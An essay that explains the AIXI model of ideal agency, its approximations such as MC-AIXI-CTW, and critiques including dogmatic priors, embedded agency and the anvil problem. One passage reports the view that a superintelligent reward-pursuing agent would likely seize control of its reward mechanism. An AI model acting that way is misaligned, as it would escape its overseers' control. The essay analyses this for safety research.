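# Is AIXI a useful model of real agency?

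## AIXI and three things it could be a model of

AIXI is a one-line mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The agent starts with no knowledge of its world. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more credence to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No machine can carry out the definition in full.

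Researchers disagree about how AIXI, an idealized agent, relates to real agents such as people, animals and AI systems. Some hold that AIXI shows what any good agent approaches as it gets better at learning and planning. Others hold that it misdescribes every agent we will ever meet, because real agents are physical parts of the world they act on, have limited computing time, and perhaps (as the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues) are better understood as coalitions of smaller agents. The two camps are sometimes arguing about different claims, and we need AIXI's definition to see where they disagree.

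### Agents and expected utility

For Hutter, an agent is anything that takes in a stream of inputs and puts out a stream of actions, and its environment is everything else. At each time step, the agent acts and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every move before the end. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every possible history. In this theory, two agents with the same policy are equivalent, whatever goes on inside them.

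The usual way to rank policies is by expected utility. Each outcome gets a number, its utility, and a policy's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability under that policy. A 30% chance of utility 10, and otherwise 0, has an expected utility of 3, so it ranks below a certain utility of 4.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument for maximising expected utility in the 1940s. They considered preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities, and set out four conditions. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks B between A and C, it finds some mixture of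 A and C exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not reverse the agent's preference between them. They proved that an agent meets all four conditions exactly when it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. The proof does not require the agent to store such a function.

*Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* discusses a case by the economist Maurice Allais in which many people violate the independence axiom, though the axiom looks harmless. The usual version can be described as a lottery with a hundred tickets. Safe pays a million dollars on every ticket. Risky pays five million on ten tickets, nothing on one, and a million on the other 89. Many people take Safe. If those 89 tickets instead pay nothing under both options, Safe pays a million on eleven tickets,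 Risky pays five million on ten, and many of the same people switch to Risky. Under the independence axiom, this change should make no difference to their choice, because the 89 tickets pay the same under both options before and after it.

There is an old dispute over whether this shows that people are irrational or that the independence axiom is too strict, and most rival theories of choice under risk drop or weaken the axiom. Completeness is also disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that a rational agent need not have a view on every pair of options, though most decision theorists still require that the gaps in an agent's preferences could be filled without contradiction.

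The theorem also doesn't specify where the probabilities come from. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took them to be objective chances, like those of a fair die, while many later theorists read them as degrees of belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. AIXI's probabilities are degrees of belief, and AIXI is distinctive because Hutter specified what they should be before any evidence arrives. AIXI is also narrower than expected-utility maximisers in general, because its utility is the sum of the rewards it receives through its input channel and it has no preferences about the state of the world beyond those rewards.

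### The formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI's choice at step $k$ like this:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ an observation, $r$ a reward, and $m$ the last step of the agent's life. The line is easiest to read from right to left.

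The letter $q$ stands for a program and $U$ for a universal computer, one that can run any program. Given a sequence of actions, $q$ outputs a sequence of observations and rewards, so each program is a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to the agent's actions. The condition under the last sum admits only programs whose output matches both the history up to step $k-1$ and one imagined future from step $k$ to step $m$. AIXI learns entirely through this condition, which permanently excludes a program from the sum once its output contradicts something the agent has seen.

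Each surviving program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. These starting weights are the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s for predicting a sequence from its beginning. The programs are deterministic, but mixtures of them can represent noisy worlds. A program's length depends on the programming language, which is set by the choice of $U$. For pure prediction this choice makes little difference in the long run, because one universal computer can imitate another with a translator of fixed length. It matters more for an agent that acts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with a bad enough prior, AIXI never converges to optimal behaviour.

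The expression in square brackets is the total reward from now to the end of the agent's life. The alternating maxima and sums are easier to understand by working backwards from the last step. At step $m$, the agent knows everything that has happened so far and takes the action with the highest average reward over the percepts that might follow. One step earlier, it averages over the percepts that might follow each action, valuing each percept on the assumption that it will then choose as well as it can. Repeating this back to step $k$ gives the value of every action available now. The maxima and sums alternate because the agent must choose its next action before seeing the next percept, but can choose later actions after seeing it. Chess programs use a similar method, but with the opponent's best reply instead of an average.

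No program can compute this line exactly. The innermost sum covers infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without outputting the next percept, and no general procedure can identify those in advance (this is Turing's halting problem). One can approximate the sum by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding a program's weight to the total whenever its output matches. The total rises towards the right value, but one never knows how far off it still is.

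Hutter concluded in 2012 that AIXI was "limit-computable", meaning that an algorithm could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the correct one, even if nobody could tell when it had. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that by default AIXI is not limit-computable. One difficulty is that when two actions have equal value, their estimated values may keep changing order forever, so the choice between them may never settle. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best avoids this problem, and Leike and Hutter proved that such an agent is limit-computable. In the notation logicians use for degrees of incomputability, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an upper bound of $\Delta^0_3$ for exact AIXI and $\Delta^0_2$, one level lower, for the version with a margin, though neither version is computable.

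### Two environments

Suppose the sum covers only two programs, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits, each describing a different environment. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to one. The agent can choose Left or Right. In the 3-bit environment, Left gives a reward of 1 and Right gives 0. In the 5-bit environment, the rewards are reversed.

For a single step, Left has an expected reward of 0.8 and Right 0.2, so AIXI picks Left. If it receives 0, the 3-bit program is ruled out because it predicted 1. The 5-bit program then has all the weight, and AIXI goes Right from then on. Planning over more steps would not change the first move, because either action reveals which environment the agent is in. Over ten steps, the expected total reward is 9.8 if AIXI starts with Left and 9.2 if it starts with Right.

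AIXI explores if we change the rewards slightly, so that Left gives 0.5 in both environments, while Right gives 0 in the 3-bit environment and 1 in the 5-bit one. With one step remaining, AIXI chooses Left. With ten steps, always going Left yields 5. Trying Right once and then doing whatever turns out best yields 10 with probability 0.2 and 4.5 with probability 0.8, or 5.6 on average. So AIXI tries Right, most likely gets nothing, and switches to Left. The two plans have the same expected reward at four steps. No curiosity bonus is needed, because the alternation of maxima and averages already includes the value of finding out.

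The real AIXI never has such a simple list of programs. In the original case, after Left gives a reward of 0, AIXI would still consider programs in which Left gives 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step. It would give them some weight, but less than the program in which Right always gives a reward, because they are longer.

AIXI has the highest average score in this example, but another agent can beat it in one of the environments. An agent that always goes Right would collect 10 points over ten steps in the 5-bit environment, where AIXI collects 9. It would collect nothing in the 3-bit environment, so its weighted average is 2. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, notes that in the full theory, too, AIXI does not earn the most in every environment, but no agent earns more on average over all computable environments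 under the universal prior.

### A standard, a prediction, a description

Someone who calls AIXI a good model of agency may mean it as a standard, a prediction, or a description. As a standard, AIXI defines optimal behaviour, and we can judge real agents by how close they come to it. The prediction is that sufficiently capable agents will behave much as AIXI would. The description is that such agents contain a weighted collection of world-models, a separate reward signal, and a planner that uses both.

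Chess shows the difference between a standard, a prediction and a description. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* compares AIXI to an idealised chess computer that works through the consequences of every possible combination of moves. That machine is beyond dispute as a standard for chess, since its play is perfect by construction. It also works reasonably well as a prediction, because stronger real programs throw away won positions less often. But it is wrong as a description, because real programs search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and the good ones owe much of their strength to ignoring the right ones.

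Economists' use of expected utility theory is similarly ambiguous. According to Stefánsson in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, neoclassical economists use the theory to explain, predict and prescribe choices. The people who switch from Safe to Risky in Allais's case are evidence against the theory's predictions, but they may still be making a mistake.

Hutter mostly treats AIXI as a standard, calling it a "gold standard" at which practical programs should aim. He and Shane Legg turned it into a scale that defines an agent's intelligence as its expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI ranks highest by definition, so its rank is not evidence that the scale measures the right thing, and Genewein and colleagues concede that one may doubt whether it does. Most computable worlds look nothing like ours, so an agent could do superbly here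 and still have a low average. They reply that narrowing the set of worlds would introduce strong assumptions of its own. That seems fair, but it defends AIXI as the standard for an agent that knows nothing at all, and we are unlikely to meet such an agent.

In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI theory at the University of Waterloo, gives the clearest account of AIXI's use as a prediction. He wants an abstract model of superintelligent agents so that he can draw conclusions about safety, and does not plan to build anything from it. AIXI is uncertain about the world but has unlimited computation, which he thinks is roughly right for an agent much smarter than anything it has to deal with. He concludes that such an agent, if it pursues a reward signal, will probably seize control of the mechanism that issues the reward. But he trusts such models more to show why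 a safety plan would fail than to show that one would work. He also points out that AIXI plans explicitly to maximise future reward, whereas standard reinforcement learning uses reward to train a system that later carries out the behaviour it has learned.

The prediction is usually supported by arguing that an agent whose choices differ from AIXI's is forgoing reward it could have expected to get, and that whatever made the agent capable (evolution, training, its own efforts) will tend to close the gap. The argument has force, but it has two problems. First, closing the gap takes computing time, which is limited for real agents but not for AIXI, so a real agent's best choice may be to leave the gap open. Second, even if agents eventually resemble AIXI, they may behave quite differently before then. If the resemblance appears only at levels of ability far beyond any we will deal with, the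 prediction could be true without being useful to us.

A reply to Wyeth's essay sensibly suggests judging such models by how close the mathematical object is to the code that runs, how strong the evidence is for the formal claims about it, and how well grounded its assumptions are. The evidence for the formal claims about AIXI is very strong, since many of them are theorems, but AIXI is about as far from the code that runs as a model can be.

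The description is the boldest of the three claims, and the easiest for a defender of AIXI to give up. Behaviour alone cannot establish it, since very different machinery can produce the same policy, or rule from histories to actions. Wyeth makes the related point in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* that there may be a concise theory of intelligence whether or not the human brain uses it. He does see AIXI's influence in some working systems, and names MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that plans with a learned model of the game. Genewein and colleagues sketch how a general agent might come to resemble the formula, with a large model trained to predict text and other data serving as the universal prior and a planning procedure on top. They regard it as an open question whether present systems work like that inside. They also grant that Hutter's theory has not been the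 main force behind modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which does not tell anyone how to build a combustion engine.

### Alexei and Emmy

The best-known objection to AIXI applies to all three claims, and most of all to the standard. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents it through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might have been, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is playing real life. She is part of the environment she is trying to change, so her choice of action is itself a fact about that environment. She is smaller than the environment, so she cannot hold a complete model of it in her head. She is made of the same stuff as everything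 around her, so she can alter herself and other things can alter her.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded, and AIXI is their main example of a dualistic agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) accept the label in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They write that AIXI assumes its own policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can change it, which is a problem for a robot that a falling weight can crush.

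Many of the guarantees for Bayesian learners such as AIXI rest on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. AIXI considers every computable world, but AIXI itself is not computable, so a world that contains it is not among its hypotheses. Realizability also fails for Emmy, because she cannot store even one hypothesis that gets the whole world right.

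Demski and Garrabrant divide what we do not understand about Emmy into four areas. Decision theory, in their sense, concerns what it means to choose the best action when the agent's choice is itself part of the world it is reasoning about. Embedded world-models concern how an agent can form a useful picture of a world bigger than itself. Robust delegation concerns how an agent can pass its goals intact to a more intelligent successor, including an improved version of itself. Subsystem alignment concerns how an agent can remain a single agent when its own problem-solving may produce parts that pursue other goals. They consider all four to be parts of a single problem, that of understanding embedded agency.

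In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant say they use AIXI as a foil, but they also write that it makes them feel they understand how Alexei works, and that they want the same kind of understanding of Emmy. Researchers disagree about whether to get there by extending AIXI or by starting again. The introduction to *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of essays, favors extending it. It argues that the theory of AIXI should be a central paradigm for this research, and that researchers should use it to state rigorously the limits of AIXI that critics have so far described only informally. The author expects that many of those limits can also be repaired within the theory or do not arise in practice.

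## MC-AIXI-CTW, a working program built from AIXI

If AIXI is a useful standard, approximating it should yield good agents. Hutter made the first attempt in 2000 with AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and gives each at most $t$ computing steps per move. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he describes the basic idea as running all these programs at every move and picking the best output.

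It is hard to tell which output is best, because a program can overestimate the future reward from the action it recommends. AIXItl therefore uses only programs that have a formal proof, no longer than a set length, that their estimates are never too high. At each move, it takes the action recommended by whichever of these programs gives the highest estimate.

Hutter calculates AIXItl's running time in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. The search for proofs happens once, before the first move, and takes time on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$, where $l_P$ is the greatest length of proof allowed. Each move then takes time on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. A 100-bit program takes up roughly as much space as a twelve-letter word, but there are about $2^{100}$ such programs. At a microsecond per program, a single move would take forty quadrillion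 years. As *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) points out, a program that simulates a person's surroundings would need to be far longer than any length $l$ for which $2^l$ is manageable. A later variant by Susumu Katayama, which he considers stronger than AIXItl, has the same problem.

Hutter wanted an agent that uses time $t$ and is at least as intelligent as every other agent that uses time $t$, but he thought such an agent might not exist. AIXItl gets its guarantee by running all its competitors, so it needs as much time as all of them combined. It shows that an AIXI-style agent can be computable, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which programs to skip, which is most of what an engineer needs to know.

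### Replacing both halves of the formula

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) produced the first AIXI approximation that ran on an ordinary workstation. They split the formula into learning (the weighted sum over programs) and planning (the alternating maxima and sums), and replaced each with a fast algorithm. Their program is usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, where MC stands for Monte Carlo, or random sampling, and CTW for context-tree weighting.

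The learning half turns every percept into a string of bits and predicts the bits one at a time. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. A small tree might work like this. If the last bit was 1, use one probability. If it was 0, look at the bit before it, and use a second or a third probability depending on what that was. The tree has no probabilities at the start and learns them by counting. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones in a given context, it puts the probability of another one at

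$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

so one zero and three ones give 0.7.

Because the right tree is unknown, the program averages over all trees up to a maximum depth, giving smaller trees more initial weight. With a maximum depth of two, there are five trees. The tree that ignores the past starts with a weight of 1/2, and the other four start with 1/8 each. This weighting applies the universal prior's bias toward short programs to a much smaller set of hypotheses.

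It is still a very large set. There are 458,330 trees of depth five or less, and Veness and colleagues used depths of 32 to 96. Context-tree weighting, a method from 1995 for predicting binary sequences, avoids going through the trees one by one. It keeps a single full tree with a count of zeros and ones at every node, and for each node $n$ above the bottom row it computes

$$P^n = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P^n_{\text{stop}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P^{n0} P^{n1}$$

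$P^n_{\text{stop}}$ is the probability of the bits seen in that context if the tree stops at $n$ and pools them all. $P^{n0}$ and $P^{n1}$ are the values for the two longer contexts that look one bit further back. The value at the top of the tree is exactly the weighted average over all the trees. A new bit changes only the nodes along one path from top to bottom, so the work per bit grows with the depth of the tree, not with the number of trees.

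Two changes turn this predictor into a model of an environment. First, the program uses actions as context but does not try to predict them. Second, the fuller version gives each bit of a percept its own tree, so that it doesn't mix up bits that mean different things. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) used a single tree for all the bits.

The planning half also has to avoid checking every possible sequence of actions and observations. In tic-tac-toe, the program has nine actions and 19,683 possible observations of the board, and it starts with no information about the rules, which most sequences break. Checking every sequence three moves long would mean working through more than five quadrillion cases.

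Instead, the program simulates futures one at a time, using a generalised version of UCT, a search algorithm from 2006 that did well in computer Go. In situations the search has already visited, it picks the action with the highest total of average reward so far and a bonus that is larger for actions it has seldom tried. It then draws a percept at random from the learned model and continues. When it reaches a new situation, it acts at random up to the planning horizon, then uses the result to update the average for every action along the way. With enough simulated futures, the averages converge on the values the full calculation would give.

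During each simulated future, the program updates its model on the simulated percepts as if they were real, then undoes the updates. This lets the search account for what the agent would learn from an action, as AIXI does.

AIXI supplied the program's overall design, but the two algorithms that made that design practical to compute came from elsewhere. Veness and colleagues compare AIXI to the minimax principle, which defines the best play against a perfect opponent without specifying how to compute it. That seems to me a roughly accurate account of what AIXI contributed.

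### Poker, tigers and Pacman

Veness and colleagues tested the program on nine small games. It started each game without the rules, learned while taking many random actions, and then played 5,000 steps with the random actions switched off. For the eight games in which it played at or near the best possible level, the table gives the experience and search it needed to do so and its average reward per step. The last column gives the score of a simpler planner that used the same learned model but compared only first actions, assuming random play after them, instead of building a search tree.

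| Game | Steps of experience | Imagined futures per move | Seconds per move | Reward per step | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
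| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The best possible average score in rock-paper-scissors is easy to work out by hand. The opponent always repeats rock after winning with it, and otherwise plays at random. The best reply is to play scissors against the random moves, which averages zero, and paper after every loss to rock. A third of the random rounds are losses to rock, and each is followed by a certain win. One round in four is therefore a certain win, so the best possible average is 0.25, which the program reached. In Kuhn poker, a two-player game with a three-card deck, the best possible average against the opponent used in the test is 1/18, or about 0.056, and the program's score is the same after rounding.

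Planning mattered most in Extended Tiger, a game with a tiger behind one door and a pot of gold behind the other. Listening helps to locate the tiger, but only while the agent is sitting, and it has to stand before it can open a door. The simpler planner lost about a point per step in this game, while the full program earned nearly four. The two did about equally well on most of the other games. Veness and colleagues attribute this to a modest set of games in which learning an accurate model matters more than planning.

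The program also matched or beat two rival learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever a comparison was possible, though five million steps is a lot of experience for a three-card game.

The ninth game was a version of Pacman in which the agent receives only 16 bits per step instead of seeing the maze. These bits cover nearby walls, the smell and sight of food, ghosts in its line of sight, and whether a power pill is active. The game has about $10^{60}$ underlying states, and nobody knows the best possible score. The program learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are worth chasing, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Its score was still improving with more experience and more search when the experiment ended.

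Veness and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. The first is the program's set of hypotheses. If predicting an environment takes a large tree, the program needs a prohibitive amount of experience, and they thought it unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound. Faster hardware would not fix this, because the program has to gather separate counts for each context.

The second is exploration. AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to bring more reward over the rest of its life than exploring gives up. This program could only look 2 to 12 steps ahead, and the benefit of exploring usually came later than that. Its designers instead made it act at random, with a probability that started at 90% or more and shrank over time. By my arithmetic from their settings, it was still choosing about 61% of its actions at random in tic-tac-toe after half a million steps of learning.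 So the program's good scores depend on random exploration, which isn't in AIXI's formula.

### A counterexample to one claim about agency

Wyeth has used MC-AIXI-CTW to argue against the view, which he attributes to Richard Ngo, that all agents consist of cooperating subagents. The program learned a variety of games from scratch, and its beliefs (the weighted trees) are cleanly separated from its goal (the reward signal). The trees themselves have no goals. They only make predictions, and each gains or loses weight according to how well it has predicted. This answers the possible objection that the program contains a huge number of trees competing for influence.

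I think the counterexample refutes the claim that every agent must be a coalition, since a single useful agent without subagents is enough to do so. A simple chess program would also be enough. Wyeth adds that the program needed very little tuning, but this slightly understates the work involved, since Veness and colleagues set the tree depth, the planning horizon and the amount of exploration separately for each game.

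It does not refute the more interesting claim, that agents need subagents to cope with domains where they must form new concepts. MC-AIXI-CTW never forms a new concept, because its designers decided in advance that it would predict from patterns in the last few dozen bits of its history, and it learns only how often a 1 follows each pattern. In Pacman they also chose which 16 bits the agent would see, and so supplied the concepts of a wall, a ghost and the smell of food. An agent that had to discover these from raw pixels might still have one set of beliefs and one goal, but this experiment gives little evidence either way.

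### Since 2010

Most later work has focused on one half of AIXI or the other. Self-AIXI changes the planning half. Wyeth and Hutter describe it as an agent that is uncertain about its own future behaviour as well as its environment, and that plans only one step ahead, choosing the action that looks best given what it expects to do afterwards. They also see a version that can reason about other agents as powerful as itself as a promising route to approximating AIXI, because an algorithm exists whose answers improve the longer it runs. That version still assumes unlimited computation.

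Work on the learning half has moved from suffix trees to neural networks. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes an attempt to train networks to imitate Solomonoff's universal prediction. The training data come from a universal computer running many different programs. The network is given the start of a program's output, but not the program, and has to predict what comes next. To predict as well as possible, it must in effect average over all the programs that fit the output so far, weighted by how often each one turns up in training. Its parameters stay fixed after training, and it adapts to a new sequence just by reading it. The results suggested that such data can teach networks general prediction strategies.

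A trained network will only come close to the ideal, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much is lost. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program for the true environment. The ideal predictor's total squared error, summed over an infinite future, is at most proportional to $K$. Suppose that a network's total training loss is within $\eta$ bits of the ideal. Li and Teng prove that its error can then grow in proportion to

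$$K + \eta \, 2^{K}$$

and that for infinitely many environments this bound is tight. On average over environments, weighted by the training prior, the extra error is only proportional to $\eta$.

Their proof shows how both can be true. Suppose the ideal predictor gives an opening sequence a probability of one in a million, and a network predicts perfectly except that after this opening it treats each of the next thousand bits as a coin toss. Each of these guesses adds at most one bit of loss, but the opening comes up only once in a million times, so the average loss is at most a thousandth of a bit, which training would barely register. Yet in an environment that always begins with this opening, the network predicts those thousand bits no better than chance.

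Li and Teng also bound the error for the cases in between. If no environment is more than $C$ times as common in use as in training, the error is at most proportional to $\log C + C\eta$. This is a reason to add synthetic examples of rare but important tasks to the training data.

All of this is about prediction, and agents may have a harder time. An agent's actions partly determine which histories it encounters, so a planner that maximizes predicted reward could steer towards the rare histories where the predictions are too optimistic. Predicting well on average over the training distribution gives little protection against that.

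### The habit that pays 0.1

Even if a program could approximate AIXI closely, AIXI might be the wrong target. The most damaging argument against it as a target comes from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), in which Leike and Hutter call their own results "entirely negative".

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent earns 0.1 per step by sticking to a habit, such as pressing the same button. Its prior assigns probability 0.95 to worlds where the first departure from the habit means zero reward forever, and 0.05 to all other worlds. Even if all those other worlds gave the maximum reward for departing, the expected reward for departing would be at most 0.05 per step. This is less than the 0.1 from the habit, so the agent keeps to it.

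As long as the agent keeps pressing the button, the two groups of worlds predict exactly the same percepts, so the percepts don't favor either group. After a million steps, the agent still gives the punishing worlds a probability of 0.95. Even if the other button gives a reward of 1 every time, the agent will never find out.

Leike and Hutter prove this for habits of any complexity. For any computable policy and any threshold $\varepsilon$ above zero, they construct a universal prior under which following the policy is the only optimal choice for as long as its expected reward stays above $\varepsilon$. This prior mixes an ordinary universal prior with one extra environment, which behaves like the ordinary mixture until the agent departs from the policy and then gives no reward forever. The extra environment has a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, so a probability of 0.95 corresponds to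 an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.053. They call this a dogmatic prior. It is still universal in the technical sense because every computable environment keeps some weight.

A pure predictor avoids this problem because it sees the next symbol whatever it guesses, while an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter give an example in which AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior built around a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. The problem disappears if AIXI maximizes only the next reward, because threatened future losses then don't affect its choices.

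A second construction works for any agent with a finite lifetime. Leike and Hutter design a universal computer whose programs scramble the agent's actions in every possible way, with equal weight on each. Every action has the same expected reward when averaged over the scramblings, so every policy is optimal.

These results undercut the formal claims that made AIXI look like a standard. AIXI scores highest on Legg and Hutter's scale of intelligence only if it uses the same universal prior as the scale. With a different prior, it can score arbitrarily close to the bottom. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is a universal prior that puts it very close to the top.

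Another claim was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Hutter proved this in 2002, but Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy, however foolish, is also Pareto optimal when the class includes every computable environment. To improve on a policy, a rival must at some point act differently from it after the same history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well in all of them.

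### Better priors and more exploration

It is hard to dismiss dogmatic priors as ones nobody would choose, because no one has managed to say what makes a universal computer natural. Leike and Hutter agree that the ones they use look unnatural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank universal computers by how easily they can simulate each other, and found that the ranking he was looking for does not exist. Another suggestion is to accept only computers that can imitate a reference computer, and be imitated by it, using a short translator, but we would still have to choose the reference computer.

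It may also fail to exclude the bad cases. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the computer used in the example above needs only about five extra bits to run the reference computer's programs. The translator in the other direction is long only if the habit takes a long program to describe, and a short program can describe pressing the same button.

The lesson is less bleak for real agents, because evolution and training give animals and AI systems expectations that suit their world, and no one expects an agent to start from an arbitrary universal computer. This does not help AIXI much, though, because a good part of these agents' competence is then in their prior, and AIXI's theory gives very little guidance on which prior to have.

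The prior matters less in some environments. Leike and Hutter mention a class in which the agent can observe the full state and can reach any state from any other. If the agent also keeps extending how far ahead it plans, it eventually learns to act optimally whatever its prior. Veness and colleagues relied on a similar assumption in their theoretical results, and their games mostly fit it, because a new round starts after the agent loses at poker or is caught by a ghost in Pacman.

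The other remedy is to add exploration. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting, which makes an agent pursue reward before it has learned much and so rely heavily on its prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, a version of AIXI with extra exploration, learns to act optimally on average over time in every computable environment, whichever universal computer defines its prior. Lattimore and Hutter had already shown that no agent can have the stronger guarantee of acting optimally at every step from some point on.

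Even the weaker guarantee may not be worth having. An agent can meet it by falling into a trap, a part of the environment that it can never leave and where rewards are low whatever it does, because acting optimally there is easy. To be sure of meeting it, BayesExp must also take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. MC-AIXI-CTW could recover from its random moves because the tiger never ended the experiment.

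## A robot that can be damaged: the anvil problem

MC-AIXI-CTW's mistakes, such as losing at poker or opening the tiger's door, could not damage the computer it ran on, but a robot's mistakes can. In the late 2000s, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in a blog comment that AIXI and AIXItl would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". The entry *Anvil Problem* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, credits him with the objection.

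His reason comes from the formula. A program in AIXI's sum can describe a robot's body, a falling anvil and a crushed circuit board in full detail. But it cannot represent that the board was choosing the actions, because the actions reach the program from outside. The formula also assumes that AIXI will choose the best action at every later step. AIXI could therefore correctly predict that the anvil will smash the board and still expect to make good decisions afterwards.

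"At some point" is too strong. With the dogmatic prior described above, AIXI would keep pressing its button and never go near an anvil. Wyeth also points out that although we cannot assume AIXI would learn to protect itself, this does not prove it would destroy itself. Any learner, human or machine, may do something fatal before learning that it is fatal. The objection counts against AIXI in particular only if AIXI would fail to learn about its own vulnerability from evidence that would be enough for other learners.

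AIXI might fail to learn that it can die. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a 2014 dialogue, a critic called Rob B argues with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia suggests adding programs that halt, so that AIXI can at least consider that its percepts might stop. Rob B answers that for any program that fits everything AIXI has seen and then halts, a shorter one fits the same data and continues, so AIXI would never strongly expect to die.

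AIXI may avoid the anvil even if it doesn't strongly expect to be destroyed. In Wyeth and Hutter's version of the theory, the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than one, and the gap allows for the chance that the interaction ends. Reward after that is usually counted as zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is the worst possible outcome, and even a modest chance of it could outweigh what AIXI expects to gain by experimenting with an anvil. But if rewards can be negative, an AIXI that expected to average −0.5 per step would prefer to die, since zero is higher.

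So AIXI can represent the end of its percepts. It has more trouble with damage that leaves it running but changes what it does.

### The Heating Up game

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) presents the complaint about AIXI's missing body as a game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize by the ordinary method for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten for a reward of 10. To crack the box, it must reverse a hash, a calculation that is easy to run forwards but extremely hard to undo. The box contains a thermometer, and if this computing overheats the agent's hardware, the box destroys the prizes and the agent gets 0, whatever it does.

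Hutter's framework cannot express the Heating Up game, because an environment in his theory receives only the agent's actions, and heat is not an action. Suppose two robots have the same policy and both work out how to crack the box, one on a cool, efficient chip and the other on a hot one. Hutter's theory treats them as equivalent, so they must get the same score in every environment, but in this game the cool robot gets 10 and the hot one gets 0.

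Limiting the agent to small programs still leaves its own hardware out of the worlds it considers. Soares describes a predictor that covers only short programs running for at most $t$ steps per turn. Running all of them takes the predictor more than $t$ steps, so simulating any world that contains the predictor also takes more than $t$ steps per turn. The predictor therefore assigns zero probability to every world in which it exists.

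In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) accepts that AIXI has a problem here but thinks the game is a poor test of it. If an approximation to AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn that long computations are followed by heat, just as it learns the effects of its other actions. If it has no such control, the game penalizes it for something it cannot control. Even then, it could predict from experience of similar situations that it was about to heat up.

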